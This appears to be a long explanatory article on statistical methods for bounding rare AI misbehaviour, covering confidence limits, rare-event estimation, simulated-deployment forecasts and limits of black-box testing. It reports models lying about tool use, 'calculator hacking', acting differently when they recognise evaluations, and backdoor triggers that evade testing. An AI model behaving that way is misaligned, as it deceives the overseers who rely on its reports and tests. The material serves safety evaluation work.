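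Some veterinary surveys reduce false alarms by requiring a second positive. *Epidemiological situation of bovine and bubaline tuberculosis in the state of Pará*, a Brazilian study, tested 40 animals in each large herd and counted the herd as infected only if at least two were positive. The skin test wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy animals, so 40 healthy animals have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm but only a 1.7% chance of producing two or more. An evaluator could apply the same rule to 40 answers from one prompt if the judge's errors on those answers are independent. The sensitivity used to calculate the upper limit must then be the chance of at least two harmful answers.

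Repeats also make sense when a new unit requires far more resources than another sample from an existing one. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that inspectors should test nine animals in each of 62 herds (558 animals) to detect a disease that has infected 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in each infected herd. By the formula above, testing one animal from each of 199 herds would detect the disease in the region just as well. But inspectors would have to visit more than three times as many farms and would learn little about any single herd.

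Training seeds are like farms in this respect. Suppose training one seed costs as much as 1,000 answers, the whole budget equals 30,000 answers, and an affected seed misbehaves in 5% of its answers. With one answer per seed, the developer could afford 29 seeds but would get no upper limit on the fraction of seeds affected. With ten answers per seed, it could still afford 29 seeds, and the limit would be 24%. With 80 answers per seed, it could afford only 27 seeds, but the limit would fall to 11%.

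Sampling more answers from each seed cannot make up for having too few seeds. Even if the test catches every affected seed, five clean seeds are compatible with a prevalence of up to 45%, and ten with up to 26%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% requires 59 clean seeds, and lowering it to 1% requires 299.

### Three hundred prompts from 15 templates

The formula for the upper limit also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 300 prompts came from 15 templates, with 20 prompts each, and that positive results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction, the design effect, is

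1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 300 prompts are then worth about 29 independent ones, and the limit on the positive fraction rises from 1% to about 10%.

Kaur warns that this calculation is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes how clustering changes a variance, not how it changes the chance of observing no positives. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own positive fraction, drawn from a beta distribution. For the 15 templates, that model gives an upper limit of 5.5%.

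However, the lower figure depends on the shape of the beta distribution. If 18% of templates gave positive results on 55% of their prompts and the other templates gave none, the correlation would again be 0.5 and the overall positive fraction would be 10%, but 15 random templates would all give no positive results 5% of the time. An evaluator who has no reason to believe in the beta distribution should therefore not claim a limit below 10%.

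When no results are positive, the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation between results from the same template. They can either take it from other data or avoid needing it by treating each template as one unit. If the templates are a random sample, 15 templates with no positive results give an upper limit of 18%, whatever the correlation.

With ten answers per prompt, this 18% is also roughly the upper limit on the fraction of prompts with a behaviour rate of at least 5%. Dividing it by the sensitivity of 0.40 is unnecessary, because if all 20 prompts in a template were affected, their 200 answers would almost certainly include a harmful one. A template with fewer affected prompts would be easier to miss but would also contribute less to the prevalence.

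### When a dangerous capability can be called absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents upper limits of this kind as hypothesis tests. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p0, and the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least that often. The evaluator must reject this hypothesis to call the capability absent, which here means only that the model succeeds less often than p0. A developer who runs too few trials therefore cannot make the claim. But a test that fails to draw out a real capability still favours the developer, because it records no successes.

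With a threshold of 1%, the test needs 299 independent trials if there are no successes and 473 if there is one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that models lacked a capability had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Those evaluations could easily have missed the capabilities, though this does not show that the models had them.

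An evaluator must either fix the number of trials in advance or use a test that allows for early stopping and extensions. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials and will declare the success rate below 1% if there are no successes. If there is one success, the evaluator extends the test to 473 trials and makes the same declaration if there are no more. When the true rate is exactly 1%, this extension raises the chance of a wrong declaration from 5% to 7.6%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test that permits a decision after every trial. The evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under a low success rate by their probability under the threshold rate, and stops once the ratio is high or low enough.

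When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. The saving must be relative to tests with a fixed number of trials that allow a few successes, because any test with a 5% error rate needs at least 299 trials without a success to show that the success rate is below 1%.

For tests of several capabilities, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide the Bonferroni correction and a less strict alternative, the Simes correction. With eight capabilities and a threshold of 1%, Bonferroni raises the number of clean trials needed for each from 299 to 505. A developer needs a correction if they will list whichever of the eight passed. No correction is needed if they will claim only that all eight are below the threshold, and will claim nothing if any test fails, because a capability at or above the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

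All these tests require the evaluator to name the capability beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead sets an upper limit on the total probability of failure types that testing has not yet revealed. A standard estimate of this probability is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 12 failure types have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will show a new type is about 0.4%. The paper's limit remains valid no matter when the evaluator stops testing. To check the limit, the researchers simulated 1,000 evaluations of 3,000 sessions each, drawn from 4,961 recorded sessions. They had already sorted the failures in these sessions into types, so they could compare every limit with the true probability.

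### Clean records on multi-step tasks

An upper limit on the success rate of single attempts can mislead when an agent tries repeatedly to complete a task with several steps. Some evaluations divide a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, into milestones and start the agent at each one separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what can be inferred about the whole task from a record with no successes.

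In their example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If its true success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, it would fail all 40 attempts in 2.5% of evaluations, so 8.8% is the upper limit on that rate at 97.5% confidence. At that limit, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row would be 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

The implications for deployment depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the same test results support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. An agent that can save its work and try again is therefore much harder to certify.

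Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance in the evaluation, whatever has happened before. Evaluators can't confirm this from the record alone. An agent that learns from its failures, or finds a way around a milestone, would violate their assumptions.

### Estimating the rare answers to one prompt

An evaluator who samples directly needs about three million answers, none of them harmful, to set an upper limit of one harmful answer in a million. Several methods estimate such rates from far fewer answers, but each requires an extra assumption.

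Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model answers a single prompt harmfully. They adjust the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, then sample answers from this modified model. They weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the modified model. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. If the modified model answers harmfully 30% of the time, and the original model is 3,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the estimate is 0.30/3,000, or one in 10,000.

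The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Direct sampling would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare once. The method could remove most of the sensitivity problem. If an evaluator accurately estimated the rates for 300 random prompts and none exceeded one in 10,000, at most 1% of prompts would have rates above that level.

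The estimates are reliable only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original model. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million times and another kind once in 100,000. If the unsafe version gives the first kind often and the second almost never, a few hundred samples will probably contain only the first. The estimate will then be about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on most commercial models.

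Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, too few to confirm rates far below one in 10,000. They also found that the rate for one wording of a request may be a poor guide to the rate for another. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but for one rewording it was 28%. An evaluator who wants an upper limit for a population of prompts therefore still has to sample many of them.

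### Sampling the worst prompts in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search among prompts instead of answers. Their method, RARETRAP, requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. They used it to estimate how often prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost endlessly. These failures waste computing resources but are not dangerous in the way weapons advice is.

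The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. From these it generates 900 variations, accepting only those whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100. It then repeats the selection with a higher cut-off. Each stage keeps about a tenth of the one before, so three stages reach roughly the 0.1% of prompts with the longest answers.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the prompts in the last set produced 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number would be expected to find only one such prompt. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was much higher, at 1.3%, and took 1,900 evaluations.

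Most of Eshra and colleagues' experiments used open models at temperature zero, where each prompt in principle either always causes the failure or never does. Those experiments therefore estimate prevalence, but in an artificial population of prompts. Each prompt is a string of about 40 tokens that the method picks by converting random numbers into points in a small language model's vocabulary space. Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate prevalence in deployment. Using a different small model changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, the estimated rate of endless repetition in Qwen3.8-27B was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another.

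The staged search also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the behaviour, as the length of an answer does. A yes/no judgement would not guide the search until it had already found a harmful answer. A harm score might work, but only if prompts with moderately high scores lie near the dangerous ones. If the dangerous prompts are unlike all the others, the search may move away from them and produce an estimate that is too low. In four comparisons, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not validate the method for much rarer events.

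### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how often the worst prompts will produce the behaviour in a deployment much larger than the evaluation. They estimate the rate p at which each test prompt produces the behaviour, take the ten highest rates, and fit a line that relates −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts with rates at least that high. They then extend the line to forecast the rates for rarer prompts.

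This means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a rate of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 1%. In base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so the factor is two thirds. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.33, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a rate of at least 4.6%. After one more, one in 100,000 should have a rate of at least 13%.

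Reading the line in the other direction gives the prevalence for a chosen baseline. Jones and colleagues tested this in cases where few or no evaluation prompts exceeded the baseline. For dangerous chemical and biological information, their forecasts were off by a factor of six to seven on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed rates, was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was the model producing a particular phrase or keyword, because its probability takes little compute to calculate.

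Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the single worst prompt were less consistent. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts cannot replace one. The researchers list uncertainty estimates as future work.

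The method assumes that the pattern among the ten worst test prompts continues among prompts far worse than any tested. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave every time, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary prompts will show no sign of it.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version of the model

Another recent method also starts from a less safe version of the model, but instead of reweighting its answers, it mixes the two models' scores for each next token. The proportions can range from all less safe to all original. Harmful answers become rarer as the original model's share grows, so the evaluator measures their rate at mixtures where it is high enough to observe, then extrapolates to the original model. For example, if the rate falls from 30% to 3% as the original model's share rises from 50% to 70%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts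 about 0.1% for the original model alone.

A 2026 experiment on the small model Qwen 3 4B tested whether the method could identify, among harmful requests that had failed 100 times in a row, those that would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the experiment tested only whether the method ranked requests correctly, which is easier than estimating their success rates. A method that underestimated every rate tenfold would rank the requests equally well but would be useless for setting an upper limit.

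The straight line is an observed pattern that no theory explains, and it may not hold for other models or behaviours. As with importance sampling, the unsafe version may also misbehave in different ways from the original. A developer can check the line by drawing many direct samples for a few prompts, but only at rates high enough for direct sampling to measure.

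## From test prompts to real deployments

An upper limit from a test applies to prompts like the tested ones, but people deciding whether to release a model want to know how it will behave in use. They also have to choose a unit, because "a fraction of deployments" can mean a fraction of user turns (single messages, each with the model's reply), users, installations (products built on the model, each with its own system prompt) or model releases.

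Which of two behaviours is more common can depend on whether we count replies, users or installations. For example, a model might have 1,000 users, split equally among 20 companies that each run their own installation. One user runs a script that sends 10,000 messages, and the other 999 send ten messages each. Behaviour X occurs in 5% of the replies to the script and nowhere else. Behaviour Y occurs once for each of 400 other users, with at least one at every company. X therefore occurs in more replies than Y, 500 against 400, but Y affects more users and more installations.

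| Unit | Share in which X occurs | Share in which Y occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Users | 0.1% | 40% |
| Installations | 5% | 100% |

X looks slightly worse than Y when counted by turns, although it affects only one person. The script produces half of all turns, so it would make up about half of any random sample of turns. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about users should therefore draw users at random first and then look at each one's messages. For a claim about installations, the evaluator should likewise draw installations first.

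### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to forecast rates of misbehaviour per turn. They drew random turns from recent traffic, kept each conversation up to and including the user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new kinds. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

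The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including harassment, extremism and lying about tool use. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all API traffic, so the results provide little evidence about other companies' deployments.

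The rates that Williams and colleagues call "prevalence" are average behaviour rates. Each conversation gets only one new reply, so the rates don't measure what fraction of conversations is affected. Simulation could measure this fraction, because an evaluator can generate many replies to the same conversation, while real traffic usually contains only one.

### Forecasts compared with real traffic

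Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They tracked nine categories of disallowed content across three changes from one model release to the next, which gave 27 changes in rate. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of the 27 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

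The difference between 92% and 54% comes from five changes, in just two categories, that only the simulation predicted. Two concerned violent wrongdoing. The other three concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts gave no prediction because no model had failed any of its extremism prompts. The researchers counted these ties as errors. Without them, the simulation predicted 9 out of 10 changes correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

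The forecasts of exact rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

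The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

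Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would give better forecasts than the previous release's rates. It did so in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed count, which gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average.

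For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rates more accurately than repeating the old ones did in 8 of 11 categories. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which the old rate is wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas GPT-5.2's rate was only about three times too low. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real traffic. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A perfect simulated environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. More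 conversations would not have corrected the calculator-hacking forecast, and a confidence interval that allowed only for sampling error would have been misleading.

### The sign-flip test over nine categories

Williams and colleagues also preregistered a comparison between the simulation's rates and rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The simulation scored better in six of nine categories, and a one-sided sign-flip test gave p = 0.0469.

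This is a kind of permutation test. For each category, the researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the nine categories have 2^9, or 512, equally likely patterns of signs. In 24 of these patterns, the average difference favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.0469.

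The calculation assumes that, under the null hypothesis, each difference is distributed symmetrically around zero. This assumption can fail even if the methods are equally good on average. For example, one method might be slightly worse in most categories and much better in a few.

The test also assumes that the signs are independent across categories. But every forecast concerns the same model, and a flaw in the simulation could affect several categories at once. If the nine categories formed three groups whose signs always changed together, only eight sign patterns would be possible, and the p-value could not be below 1/8, or 0.125.

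Three categories (sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism) account for most of the simulation's advantage. Leaving out any one of them would double the p-value to 0.094. The comparison method was also weak, because it estimated each category's rate from a line fitted to only three earlier releases. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4.

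The forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release gave a p-value of 0.135. After the release, but before seeing the outcomes, the researchers improved the simulation, which lowered the p-value to 0.006. They later corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, which raised it to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not regard the result as confirmatory.

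### New misbehaviour above three turns in 100,000

The third preregistered hypothesis was that no new type of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's turns. The audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none.

The threshold comes from a calculation like the one for upper limits. The researchers assumed the audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed there were at most ten new types and divided the allowed 5% error rate among them, leaving 0.5% for each. A type that occurs in 0.00286% of turns would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

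The assumption of a perfect audit is hard to verify. Williams and colleagues support it by reporting that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment they know of in this traffic. They call this evidence limited because it involves one fairly common behaviour. If the audit missed half of all new types of misalignment, no matter how often they appeared, finding none would not support the claim at 95% confidence.

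A rate below the threshold can still produce many cases. In a service with 100 million turns a day, a behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of turns would appear about 2,900 times daily. OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so these require adversarial testing or the rare-event methods described earlier.

### Changes from week to week

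The researchers sampled turns at random from eligible traffic, so the turns can be treated as independent draws, even though turns from the same user resemble one another. But the sample represents only the weeks in which they collected it.

Williams and colleagues compared how much each behaviour's rate varied within a release with how much it changed between adjacent releases. The variation within a release was larger for the median category, but the changes between releases were larger for the categories that varied most. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes in what users asked and from adjustments OpenAI made during a release, such as updates to the system prompt.

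Users' questions change over time, so conversations from different weeks are not exchangeable. If an evaluator pooled two releases' traffic and reshuffled the release labels, a seasonal change in users' questions could look like a change in the model. Having both models reply to the same old conversations avoids this, as does reshuffling labels only within each prompt, because both methods compare the models on the same inputs.

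Drift also makes ordinary error bars too narrow for forecasts. A behaviour that occurs 210 times in 700,000 turns has a rate of 30 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 26 to 34. If rates typically change by a factor of 1.5 from one week to the next, the following week's rate could easily be 20 or 45. The GPT-5.4 sample covers just two weeks, so it provides little information about such changes, despite its size.

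Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic, but they also tested much older conversations by replaying 100,000 from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, and the simulations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outside evaluators could therefore obtain rough estimates without private data, at least for ChatGPT.

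For claims about releases, the sample size is four. Even if all four showed a behaviour, the one-sided 95% lower bound would be 0.05^(1/4), so the strongest possible claim would be "more than 47% of releases". That claim would also require the four to be independent random draws from a population of releases, but they were successive models in one company's series.

### Test prompts that look like tests

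Most evaluations use prompts written or selected for testing, which can differ from real traffic in ways a model can recognise. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real traffic. In every group of traditional evaluations, the copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of transcripts from real traffic. If test prompts and user prompts were exchangeable, these rates would be equal.

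The detector relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated deployments were much harder to tell from real use, and the detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests.

A test can give an accurate estimate even if the model recognises it as a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings and restrictions in evaluations and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and a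 false description had the opposite effect from a true one. A fraction measured on tests that a model recognises could therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the model thinks the evaluator wants.

### Triggers that are rare in the test and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies how wrong an evaluator can be when the inputs that trigger harmful behaviour are much rarer in testing than in use. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather and sold to someone in a snowy region. Another is a language model tested on prompts that contain little toxic language, although some of its users write that way constantly.

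Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger and δ the share of prompts in use that do. Consider two models that behave identically except on triggers, where one is safe and the other is harmful. The chance that m random test prompts include no trigger is (1 − ε)^m, in which case the two models produce the same results. Their rates of harm in use nevertheless differ by δ × L, where L is the difference between their rates of harm on triggers. No single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, the expected error of any estimate is at least

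(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

With 1,000 test prompts, an ε of 0.01%, a δ of 20% and an L of 1, the expected error is at least 4.5 percentage points. The test has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. An evaluator who then saw no harmful answers would calculate an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit is correct for the population the test prompts came from, but the harmful model would misbehave on 20% of prompts in use.

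These limits apply to evaluators who sample at random from the test distribution. For evaluators who choose each prompt based on earlier answers, Srivastava's bound depends on ε instead of δ. In the example, it falls to about 0.002 percentage points, which is too small to matter in practice. Such evaluators are guaranteed to make a large error only if they lack something, such as a secret key that activates the behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model could contain a trigger that no evaluator could find in a feasible amount of time by querying the model.

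The results describe the worst case, in which the model's answers give no hint of the problem outside the triggers. Real models can give such hints, as when models fine-tuned on recipes for poisonous fish also misbehaved on generic questions.

Replaying recent traffic brings ε closer to δ for triggers that users already send. It doesn't help with triggers that a new tool introduces, or with uses that the new model's greater capability makes possible.

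### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that 56 in 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy. OpenAI described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a harassment forecast of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. This was less than a sixth of the forecast for the earlier model, but most of the drop seems to come from changes in how OpenAI measured the behaviour. When OpenAI simulated both models with the same updated method, it found about the same overall rate of disallowed content and no significant change in harassment.

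Those changes also prevented a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic, and OpenAI said it would prioritize such checks in later cards. It checked the updated simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. This tests the simulated environment, but not whether traffic will change after the next release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to coding work inside the company. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 tasks, while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. If the tasks are independent, a sign test gives a p-value of at most about 0.0001, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI cautions that the results do not directly measure safety in external use.

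Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Replaying real work therefore doesn't always hide that it is a test. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This check can't remove cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

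These simulations regenerate only the final turn of a conversation or task, so they may miss problems that develop over a longer period. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs.
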